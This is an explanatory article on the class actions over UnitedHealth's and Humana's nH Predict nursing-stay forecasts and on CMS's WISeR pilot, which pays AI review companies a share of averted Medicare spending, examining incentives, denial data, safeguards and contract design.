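Medicare Advantage members have brought separate class actions against UnitedHealth Group and Humana over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs allege that both insurers let the forecasts override doctors and stopped paying for care too early. Both insurers deny this, and neither court has ruled on the allegations. But UnitedHealth has had to describe how its staff use the tool, and a judge has ordered it to hand over records of the tool's design goals and expected savings.

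### naviHealth and its forecasts

naviHealth manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage plans. It reviews requests for nursing-facility care in advance and then reviews each stay while it continues. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020. The price was roughly $2.5 billion, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry. UnitedHealth renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial* notes.

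Before the purchase, naviHealth had offered insurers contracts in which it took on the risk of post-acute spending. UnitedHealth's brief describes naviHealth's services but does not explain how the plans pay for them. Ownership matters as much as payment terms, because UnitedHealth owns both naviHealth and the plan, so the group bears the cost when its members are readmitted to hospital. A separate contractor may pay nothing for readmissions. For Humana's members, naviHealth has been a contractor owned by a competitor.

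nH Predict compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients, according to the plaintiffs' description in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). Potter puts the number of earlier patients at about six million. UnitedHealth Group lists the outputs:

- the estimated length of the nursing-facility stay
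- the physical abilities the patient may regain there
- how intensive the therapy should be
- the chance of a return to hospital
- the help the patient will need after leaving
- where similar patients went next

NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, and about 122 doctors called medical directors. Suppose nH Predict estimates that the woman with the broken hip will stay 16 days. On UnitedHealth's account, her coordinator uses the forecast to arrange home care or equipment in time and to help choose when to review her stay. At each review, the coordinator collects the facility's notes and either extends her coverage or refers the case to a medical director. Only medical directors can deny care, and UnitedHealth maintains that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

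Even if all of this is accurate, the forecast can affect how many stays end early, because it helps determine when a stay comes up for review. Suppose a doctor makes every denial, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage for a patient who needs 30 days. If a short forecast leads to reviews on days 7, 14, 21 and 28, her chance of losing coverage too early is about 19%. If a longer forecast leads to reviews only on days 21 and 28, it is about 10%. These numbers are hypothetical, but an auditor could calculate the real ones from the forecasts and the dates and outcomes of the reviews.

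UnitedHealth also states that medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny a stay in advance, and that coordinators have not used it in any part of those advance reviews since May 2023. The second statement suggests that some coordinators used it in those reviews before then.

### The reported 1% target

In a 2023 investigation of nH Predict, the health news outlet STAT reported from internal documents that naviHealth's target for that year was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. According to Potter, staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor advised.

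For a 16-day forecast, 1% is about four hours. No coordinator could meet that for every patient, so the target makes sense only as an average over many stays. If the forecasts are right on average, staff could meet it while every patient stayed as long as she needed. The five hip patients in the earlier example needed 100 days in total, exactly what the model projected. But suppose the next five have the same projection but are a little frailer and need 110 days. The target allows 101, so the coordinator has to cut nine days, and most of them will come from the longest stays, which belong to the patients who need the most care.

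A target can also make the model look more accurate than it is if staff work to make stays match its forecasts.

An insurer that wanted to plan accurately would be concerned about stays that were shorter than projected as well as those that were longer. Records of evaluations and discipline would show whether naviHealth ever questioned a coordinator because her patients left sooner than projected. If it questioned only coordinators whose patients stayed longer, the target worked as a limit on care.

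UnitedHealth has publicly replied that nH Predict is a guide that helps providers and families plan care, and that the company does not use it to make coverage decisions. HealthPayerIntelligence quotes a similar statement that only physician medical directors make adverse coverage decisions. Neither statement addresses the reported target. A coordinator who needs shorter stays to meet it can refer more patients to a medical director, and medical directors who review more cases will probably deny more of them.

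The main factual claims stood as follows in autumn 2026:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| naviHealth has reviewed stays for UnitedHealth's plans since July 2019 | Established: UnitedHealth states it |
| Coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates | Established: UnitedHealth states it |
| naviHealth had a 1% target for 2023 | Reported by STAT from internal documents; no court has ruled on it |
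| Staff risked discipline if they departed from the forecast | Alleged in both lawsuits and reported by STAT |
| nH Predict took the place of doctors in decisions to deny care | Alleged; both insurers deny it |
| Medical directors judge each case individually, without relying on nH Predict | Asserted by UnitedHealth; the plaintiffs dispute it |

### The Senate subcommittee's denial rates

In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report based on data and documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 10.9% of advance requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities alone was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

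The other two insurers showed different patterns. Humana's denial rate for post-acute care in 2022 was more than 16 times its rate for all requests, and its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs for weeks at a time, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. At CVS, which owns Aetna, the post-acute denial rate was about three times the company's overall rate. The post-acute rate stayed fairly stable from 2019 to 2022, but CVS put 57.5% more post-acute requests through prior authorization, so it issued many more denials.

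UnitedHealth called the report a partisan mischaracterisation that ignored Medicare's own demand for closer scrutiny of post-acute care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) on access to documents in the UnitedHealth case cited the report for the point that the denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The magistrate judge was deciding whether the plaintiffs could see records from those years, not whether the tool had caused the increase.

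The figures show that UnitedHealthcare quickly changed what it approved. Patients' needs are unlikely to have changed enough in two years to double the denial rate. But naviHealth's staff, training and review procedures arrived at the same time as its software, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate the software's effect from theirs. The pandemic also makes 2020 a poor baseline, because many insurers suspended some prior authorization that spring.

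These rates have two more specific problems as evidence about nH Predict. First, the overall post-acute figures include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth does not use the tool, according to a declaration that the judge accepted. The ninefold rise for nursing facilities avoids this problem. Second, all these figures are for advance requests, while the lawsuits are mostly about coverage that ended when patients were already in a facility.

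A better comparison would use the number of early terminations per 1,000 nursing-facility stays before and after July 2019, alongside the same rate at plans that did not use naviHealth. It still would not show how many of the terminations were wrongful. UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs data on how many termination notices it issued.

The subcommittee also found that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. The finding concerns only discussion of such a model, not its use. An insurer could use one to find and correct mistaken denials before anyone appealed. It could also use the model to deny care where it expected no appeal, which would remove what little financial deterrent appeals provide.

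### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In a complaint filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, his estate blames the nH Predict algorithm for ending his coverage. The estate and the other plaintiffs want to represent everyone who bought a Medicare Advantage plan from UnitedHealth and lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 14, 2019.

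They sued under state law for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and violations of several states' insurance statutes. Their position was weak from the start because Congress made federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans override state law on the same subject, except for licensing and solvency rules. On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims on that ground. According to UnitedHealth Group's summary of the ruling, deciding those claims would have required him to judge whether patients were entitled to more benefits or whether clinical decisions were reasonable, and federal law governs both.

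Two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. UnitedHealthcare's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a member's benefits, states that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make claim decisions. Tunheim reasoned that a court could use the company's own documents, without applying Medicare's rules, to determine whether it had kept that promise. In June 2025 he denied UnitedHealth's request to reconsider but clarified that the case covers only breaches of the terms in those documents.

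The plaintiffs can therefore win without proving that Gene Lokken needed another day of care, and proving it might not be enough to win. The case may also do little to restrain other insurers, because a plan could avoid a similar claim by promising less, for example by telling members that software may contribute to coverage decisions. Federal rules on algorithms would still apply, but members would no longer have this promise to enforce.

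In August 2025, UnitedHealth proposed limiting the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in decisions about the named plaintiffs, after which it would ask the court to rule in its favour. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused on September 8. She found that splitting the case would cause unnecessary delay and duplicate work, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In her later order, she added that the facts about individual patients and the company's general practice were too closely connected to separate.

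The refusal matters because one patient's file may look normal. If a doctor signed the denial and gave a clinical reason, only a comparison with other patients' files would show that such reasons tend to appear on the day the software projected.

### What the March 2026 order opened

By February 2026, UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents and was objecting to several further requests. It argued that the plaintiffs were seeking material unrelated to a narrow contract dispute. Elkins ruled on March 9.

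| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its design goals and expected benefits, who developed it, and whether the company designed it to take over doctors' decisions | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Records of the naviHealth purchase that concern post-acute claims, and projected savings on those claims | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
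| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, from November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | |
| Investigations | Records of government investigations into nH Predict or the handling of post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
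| Individual denials | Names and contact details of the staff who decided to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class | The same details for the rest of the class |

Elkins also set January 1, 2017 as the starting date for records of nursing-facility policies and training. UnitedHealth had wanted July 1, 2019, the day it began using nH Predict. With the earlier date, the plaintiffs can compare practices in the two and a half years before the tool was introduced to those afterward.

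She withheld the source code and data because the contract claims depend on who made the decisions. Without them, the plaintiffs' experts cannot run successive versions of the model on the same patients to see whether the predicted stays got shorter. For these claims, the business records may be more useful. If the case for buying naviHealth assumed a certain fall in days per stay, the plaintiffs can compare that figure with the staff targets and with what happened to patients. Savings alone would prove little, since good discharge planning also shortens stays. A target that staff could meet only by ending coverage sooner than the notes justified would be much stronger evidence.

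The plaintiffs' lawyers receive the documents, but the public sees only what later appears in unsealed filings. UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply and then received an extension to April 29, according to *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim* (Hilton, 2026). The plaintiffs did not oppose a further extension.

### Premiums, bids and the schedule

The current dispute is over money. One of the plaintiffs' theories is that members paid for an insurance plan with human review and received a cheaper product, so each overpaid by the difference, which the plaintiffs call a price premium. To calculate it, they want the bids that UnitedHealth sends to Medicare each year, which contain the figures behind each plan's premium.

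UnitedHealth responded by invoking the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars customers from suing a company for charging a price that it filed with a regulator and the regulator accepted. The deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that they had described their theory in the original complaint, and that UnitedHealth had tried to make them consent to the new defence before it would answer requests for the bids. They also cited an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not protect a practice that a company had never disclosed to the regulator.

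Elkins allowed the defence on September 1, 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), and UnitedHealth added it to its answer three days later. She did not decide whether the doctrine applies. If it does, it could defeat the price-premium theory. The plaintiffs have an alternative claim for losses caused by the breach itself, but those losses differ from patient to patient, which makes a class action harder to sustain. Even if the doctrine does not apply, any overpayment under the price-premium theory may be small or difficult to measure, because most Medicare Advantage members pay no premium beyond the one that everyone pays for Medicare's doctor coverage.

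The schedule has slipped repeatedly. An October 2025 order set a September 2026 deadline for the plaintiffs' motion for class certification, which asks the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) moved that deadline to December 31, 2026, and set a trial-ready date of December 6, 2027. After allowing the new defence, Elkins postponed the plaintiffs' expert reports by a month, to October 14. Another scheduling order followed on September 18, so the later dates may have moved as well. Georgetown Law's list of major filings showed no certification motion as of October 12. Estates replaced two more of the plaintiffs during 2026.

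### *Barrows v. Humana*

Humana members filed a similar case in Kentucky in December 2023. They allege that Humana used nH Predict in place of doctors' recommendations, that it disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the tool's forecasts, and that staff refused to show patients its reports. Without the report, a patient cannot argue that the forecast left out something about her.

Humana's reply is blunter than UnitedHealth's. In the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document that both sides submit, Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" and says it did not use nH Predict to make adverse decisions. It maintains that physician medical directors made every denial individually, using only Medicare's coverage criteria. It also objects that the proposed class probably includes millions of people.

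The class is so large because the plaintiffs' main complaint is about the review process they paid for. Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings ruled on August 15, 2025 that most of the claims concerned this process and did not depend on whether any denial was wrong. On that reasoning, a member who never entered a nursing facility could still have overpaid. Claims for breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud went ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025), though Tunheim had dismissed a similar unjust-enrichment claim against UnitedHealth.

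The contract claim against Humana may be harder to prove than the one against UnitedHealth. UnitedHealthcare's documents named the people who would make decisions. Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes the promise at issue as one to work with members' doctors to help members get "the most appropriate care". Humana also argued that its Evidence of Coverage was not a contract, but Jennings pointed out that the document describes itself as "part of our contract with you".

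Jennings also had to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue before completing Medicare's levels of appeal, which none of them had done. She excused them for any claim that required it, because some members had allegedly suffered medical setbacks that later payment could not repair and further appeals appeared futile. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, allegedly received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal. Humana allegedly issued five more after her next hospital stay. The plaintiffs also claim that Humana usually pays when a case reaches an administrative law judge, which ends the appeal before it can get to court. Jennings's ruling does not establish that these allegations are true, because a judge must assume they are at this stage.

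In its *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky required the plaintiffs to file for class certification by October 15, 2026. Humana's response is due by January 13, 2027, and the plaintiffs' reply by April 13, so a decision on certification is unlikely before spring 2027.

### The "90% error rate"

Headlines and social media posts often say nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The number comes from the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth and Humana cases, who allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. In the Humana complaint, it refers to reversals in internal appeals or before administrative law judges. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that the UnitedHealth plaintiffs also allege that more than 80% of prior authorization denials are reversed.

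The same plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that figure and the 90% reversal rate are both correct, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials would go unreviewed, so the true share of wrongful denials could be almost anything. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials, but people who are very ill or alone may have strong cases and never appeal.

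The 0.2% figure is doubtful for these patients. It may come from KFF, which found a share just below that in 2021 among people with individual insurance from the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. For Medicare Advantage, Potter cites an appeal rate of about 12% for prior authorization denials in 2023, with more than 80% of those appeals succeeding. Neither figure covers stays that a plan cut short, which go through the separate fast appeal.

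Some of the plaintiffs' other allegations also make the 90% figure harder to interpret. If Humana pays claims to avoid a ruling, some reversals reflect its legal strategy rather than a finding that the patient met the coverage criteria. If it issues a new denial after each successful appeal, one patient can account for many reversals, and Merkley could account for as many as a dozen.

nH Predict only forecasts the length of a stay, so even a reliable count of wrongful denials would not give its error rate. Its errors are the differences between its forecasts and the days patients turned out to need, which neither the plaintiffs nor UnitedHealth has published. To connect the forecasts with wrongful denials, someone would have to take a random sample of terminated stays, have independent clinicians compare the notes with the coverage criteria, and check whether the wrongful terminations cluster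 around the projected discharge date.

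## Paying AI reviewers a share of averted spending

The documents containing UnitedHealth's financial expectations for nH Predict are not yet public, but the terms of a newer arrangement are. Since January 2026, CMS has run the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a pilot in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review selected services in Original Medicare, and CMS pays them a share of the averted spending, which is the amount Medicare would have paid for the services they deny. Doctors in those states still earn more by providing more care, but the companies reviewing that care earn more when Medicare does not pay for it.

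Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements* reports that less than 1% of Original Medicare's spending on Part B, which covers doctors and outpatient care, was subject to prior authorization in 2023. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, cites an estimate that the pilot applies to 6.4 million people, nearly a fifth of those in Original Medicare. In any one year, most of them will not need the selected services, which include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

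WEDI (2025), a health-data industry group, lists one company in each of six states: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

### Asking first or billing first

A doctor in Ohio who wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain can ask Innovaccer for approval first. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company normally has three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. An approval lasts 120 days. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians.

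She can also give the injection without asking first. Medicare's regular contractor then holds her claim while the company requests the medical records, and it denies the claim if she does not send them within 45 days. Bair warns that if payment delays are long or unpredictable, clinics may ask patients for deposits or stop offering the service.

The appeals process covers only denied claims. To use it after a denied request, the doctor has to give the injection anyway and send Medicare a bill that she knows the contractor will deny. If she is unwilling to take that risk, the patient cannot appeal.

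### The formula

For each denial that lasts, the company receives:

regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

- The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state, over the previous 12 months, for the service and most other items billed with it on the same day. CMS updates the prices and leaves out the patient's share.
- The discount is the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare denied in that state in 2025 for lack of medical necessity. CMS subtracts it because the companies did not produce those savings.
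- The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60 to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

If the benchmark is $2,000 and the discount is 10%, a lasting denial earns the company $450 at full quality and $405 at the worst score. An approval earns nothing. A company with the worst score could make up the difference by denying about 11% more requests.

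The payment rises with the price of the service. At the same discount, denying a $20,000 service would earn the company $4,500. This gives companies a reason to focus on the services where Medicare could save most, but it also makes wrongful denials of those services the most profitable.

If the doctor billed without first asking for approval, CMS applies the same percentages to the amount it would have paid on the denied claim. It settles each quarter's payments at least 120 days after the quarter ends, although it may advance half of the expected sum.

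These terms come from version 4.0 of the guide, dated May 1, 2026, which made only minor wording changes. A February version had clarified deadlines, types of decision and exemptions. CMS last amended the payment method on December 23, 2025, nine days before the pilot began. An auditor should check which version applied in the quarter under review.

By contrast, CMS pays Medicare's regular contractors what their reviews cost, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), so their pay does not depend on how much spending they avert.

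### What a doubtful denial is worth to the company

The WISeR companies gain when Medicare spends less but lose nothing when it spends more, so they are not fully risk-bearing. They also pay for none of the patient's later care, so s in the earlier calculation is zero. Approving a request therefore never earns a company more than a denial that stands, however badly the patient needs the care.

Suppose the company is unsure about a request. Let r be the probability that a denial is later reversed, and h the average extra cost of handling resubmissions and calls. The company's gain from denying the request is then:

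$450 × (1 − r) − h

If h is $100 and half of such denials are reversed, the company gains an average of $125 per denial. It makes money overall unless more than about 78% are reversed.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that companies have a reason to decide correctly the first time. A company receives one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits, and bears the cost of each extra review. That cost, h in the formula, discourages wrongful denials only if reviews are expensive or doctors resubmit often.

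The guide also has a 120-day limit that weakens this argument. Suppose the company denies the man's injection in January, his doctor gives up, and the company approves a new request in June. Because more than 120 days have passed, the guide treats the two requests as unrelated for payment purposes, so the company keeps its $450 even though Medicare ends up paying for an injection. If the company denies the June request too, the guide's wording appears to allow a second payment.

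A company can also earn money from a denial when the patient's condition is not in dispute. The guide allows companies to deny requests because of technical errors or insufficient information, and its payment conditions do not exclude such denials. However, companies dismiss requests that lack basic details, such as a valid Medicare number, and earn nothing from them.

Unlike a capitated plan, the company also earns nothing when doctors stop requesting a service, because it needs a request or a claim to deny. If the paperwork deters a doctor, Medicare keeps the whole saving.

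### What the safeguards catch

CMS has several safeguards against wrongful denials, and they depend on different people noticing the error.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews every denial | Software errors that are plain from the patient's file | Evidence that the software left out of its summary; the clinician's own errors |
| Unlimited resubmissions and calls with a clinician | Denials over missing records, if the clinic has staff to try again | Denials that the clinic or patient accepts |
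| No payment after a successful appeal | Wrongful denials where the clinic provided the service anyway | Patients who went without the service |
| Audits and quality scores | Wrongful denials that nobody contested | Errors outside the audited sample |
| Exemptions for providers with high approval rates | Needless reviews of doctors whose requests nearly always qualify | Doctors with few requests, or with low approval rates caused by wrongful denials |
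| Corrective plans, withheld payments and termination | Failures across many cases, such as late decisions | A wrong decision that arrives on time with a complete letter |

When a resubmission or appeal succeeds, the company loses its payment for that denial, but it would have earned nothing from an approval either. Apart from the handling cost and any effect on its quality score, it is no worse off than if it had approved the request at the start.

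Audits are therefore the most important of these safeguards, because they can find errors that no doctor or patient has challenged. But if an audit lowers a company's quality score, the formula cuts its pay by at most 10%. The score also rewards speed, so prompt decisions could partly offset inaccurate ones. To impose a stronger penalty, CMS would have to use its power to withhold payment or remove the company. Lawmakers have asked CMS when it will release its audits and what would lead it to remove a company, according to Healthcare Dive.

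CMS also plans to measure whether patients use alternative services or still have urgent needs after a denial. Bair considers these measures reasonable but incomplete. For a man with back pain, the important results are how much pain he is in and how well he can move, and billing records contain little about either.

To earn an exemption, a provider must submit at least 10 requests in an assessment period of up to a year and have at least 90% of them approved. A company may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. If a clinic submits 20 requests that all meet the coverage criteria and the company wrongly denies three, the clinic's approval rate is 85% and it remains under review.

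The companies may still benefit from exemptions. At a 90% approval rate, 100 requests produce ten denials, worth at most $4,500 to the company in our example. If each review costs more than $45, the company saves money by exempting the clinic. Exemptions were due to begin in July 2026, and National Law Review advised providers in Washington to check whether Virtix had sent them a notice.

### CMS's case for the pilot

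A pain clinic paid for each service can earn more by giving injections that do patients little good. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS cited an estimate putting waste at about 25% of US health spending. The pilot gives the AI companies a financial reason to look for that waste. Medicare pays them nothing for reviews that find none, and in our example it keeps $1,550 of the $2,000.

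Skin substitutes are CMS's best example. Medical Economics (2026) reports that spending on them soared in Original Medicare but not in Medicare Advantage, and attributes the difference to prior authorization. The comparison is uncontrolled, but differences in patients' wounds are unlikely to explain a surge in only one programme.

The choice of services also limits the possible harm. According to Bair, CMS selected services that have published coverage criteria, are usually elective, are not the first treatment for a condition, and have drawn earlier reports of fraud or waste. Some could also endanger patients if doctors use them inappropriately. The pilot excludes emergency care and services that would pose a significant risk if substantially delayed. It does not change Medicare's coverage criteria.

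These are good reasons to review the selected services more closely, but weaker reasons to pay reviewers only for denials, since a reviewer on a flat fee could apply the same criteria. The argument would also weaken if CMS extended the pilot to services that are more urgent. A June 2025 planning document, described by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, listed air ambulances, cancer treatment, MRI scans and drugs without public coverage criteria as possible additions in later years. CMS has not adopted them.

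### The fall in use

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they compared monthly use of the selected services in the six pilot states with use in the rest of the country, from two years before the pilot through its first six months. The data came from Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patients' electronic health records.

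Neprash and Barnett also examined a control group of services that CMS had originally planned to include in the pilot but never did. If something else had reduced this kind of care in the six states, use of those services should have fallen too. The first two columns of figures below show the raw changes reported in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). The others show the study's estimates of the change compared with trends elsewhere.

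| Services | Pilot states | Other states | Estimated effect over six months | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% | −15% | −21% | −9% |
| Other selected services | −22% | −4% | About −20% | −21% | −18% |
| Planned but never included | −2% | +5% | No significant change | | |

The control group makes it much more likely, though not certain, that the pilot caused the fall. In the raw figures, use of the control services also fell by about 7% relative to other states. That could be chance, but if the difference was real, something other than the pilot may have caused part of the fall in the selected services.

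The estimate for injections also depends on what would have happened without the pilot. Use in the pilot states fell by only 7%, and most of the gap came from growth elsewhere. If injections would have grown more slowly in the pilot states anyway, the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

The effect on injections more than halved between the first quarter and the second. The University of Minnesota suggests that the companies and clinics may have fixed early problems, or that doctors may have learned what the reviewers required. Some patients may also have received injections in spring that the pilot had delayed in winter. In that case, part of the first-quarter drop in injections was a delay rather than a saving.

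Neprash emphasised that the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Barnett, in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), questioned whether the extra work would be worthwhile if it changed little about who received care. The database also draws only on organisations that use Epic's records software, and small clinics and wound-care suppliers that use other systems may have responded differently.

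The study also cannot separate the effects of AI and the payment formula from that of prior authorization, because all three were introduced together. The fall may have come from denials, delays or doctors who stopped requesting approval, but the companies earn money only from denials. If doctors stopped requesting approval, as they probably did in most cases in the drug study by Brot and colleagues, CMS could have had much of the saving without paying anyone a share of it.

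Data from Ohio could help separate these explanations. According to EFF, Innovaccer told CMS shortly before the launch that it would automatically approve every request there until its software was fully working. If use of the selected services fell as much in Ohio during that period as in the other pilot states, denials cannot have been the main cause of the decline.

### Denials, delays and warnings

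Much of what the public knows about the companies' work comes from a lawsuit that EFF filed against CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 others in October. EFF campaigns for tighter limits on automated decisions by government, but many of the records are the agency's and the companies' own documents.

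Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved, a much higher rate than the roughly 7% that Medicare Advantage plans denied in 2022. But CMS chose the services under review because it suspected overuse, and many early requests may have lacked the right documents. The count may also include several denials of the same request.

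CMS itself had concerns about four of the six companies within weeks of the launch. Hanson describes the letters CMS sent between January and March and the replies EFF obtained.

| Company | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter on February 6, some for 23 days | It took full responsibility and had resolved most of the causes |
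| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal, due on January 5, was still not working when an extension ran out on February 5 | None in the released records |
| Zyter (Arizona) | It had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | It had joined about a month late; the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix (Washington) | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its denials raised questions about whether it was following guidance | None in the released records |

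A rushed launch is a better explanation for the delays than the payment formula, since an unanswered request earns a company nothing. Innovaccer's automatic approvals would have earned it nothing either. CMS started the pilot six months after announcing it, and EFF reports that Innovaccer had warned the agency that there was no time for full testing. The complaint about Virtix's denials is more relevant to the formula, because a company paid per denial would gain from denying too much.

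CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix, but it did so because Virtix missed the 72-hour deadline, according to *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), an alert from the law firm Parker Poe. CMS can easily prove that a decision was late by comparing two dates, but it would have to review patients' files to prove a pattern of wrongful denials.

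Delays can still harm patients. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. Medical providers in Ohio wrote on a feedback form that patients had cried in pain while they waited, and one provider reported waiting more than six weeks for a request's tracking number. People with bad experiences are more likely to fill in such a form, so it does not show how common these cases were. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) also reports that some doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while federal officials argued that prior authorization can help reduce fraud and contain costs.

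The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026, and the results appear in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office. According to Hanson, patients had previously received the procedures within about two weeks, but approval alone was now taking four to eight weeks. Hospitals had also hired staff to handle the paperwork.

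Hospitals earn money from these procedures, and Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, opposes the pilot. The survey covers only 16 hospitals in the state where Virtix works, so it can't represent all six states. But CMS's complaints about Virtix make the reported long waits there credible, and CMS could check them using the dates of requests and decisions. Neither the survey nor the letters show how many patients went without care that met the coverage criteria.

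### GAO and Congress

The pilot's legal position has been in dispute since before it began. In December 2025, four senators asked GAO whether the Congressional Review Act required CMS to submit the notice announcing WISeR to Congress. The Act requires federal agencies to send each new rule to both chambers before it takes effect, and gives Congress a special procedure for rejecting it. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, replied that the notice was only guidance and that the Act did not apply.

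GAO disagreed on May 12, 2026, concluding that the notice was a rule because it imposed new requirements on providers and could affect decisions about their claims. GAO did not decide whether the pilot was good policy or whether any denial was wrongful, and the companies continued their reviews.

In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in Original Medicare. In July, the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up Democratic Senator Ron Wyden's resolution to repeal the pilot. The House bill then stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot in place.

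As of early December 2026, the pilot is still running. The stopgap law expires on December 11, so opponents may try to add a funding ban to the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the pilot. Unless Congress or CMS stops it, the pilot will run until the end of 2031. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services.

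## Writing the specification and the vendor contract

CMS published the WISeR formula, so outsiders can calculate what it rewards. Plans and medical groups usually settle the same matters privately, in a specification of what the developer will build and a contract that sets what the vendor earns. Nine choices in these documents strongly affect whether a review tool withholds care that patients are owed. Each safer choice has a drawback, usually that it takes more of clinicians' time or averts less spending.

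### The question put to the model

The developer should design the system to check the record of the woman with the broken hip against each coverage criterion separately. A plan that already owns a length-of-stay model will be tempted to use it to predict how long patients like her usually stay, and its finance staff may prefer to predict what she will cost. Neither prediction determines whether the plan must cover another week of her care.

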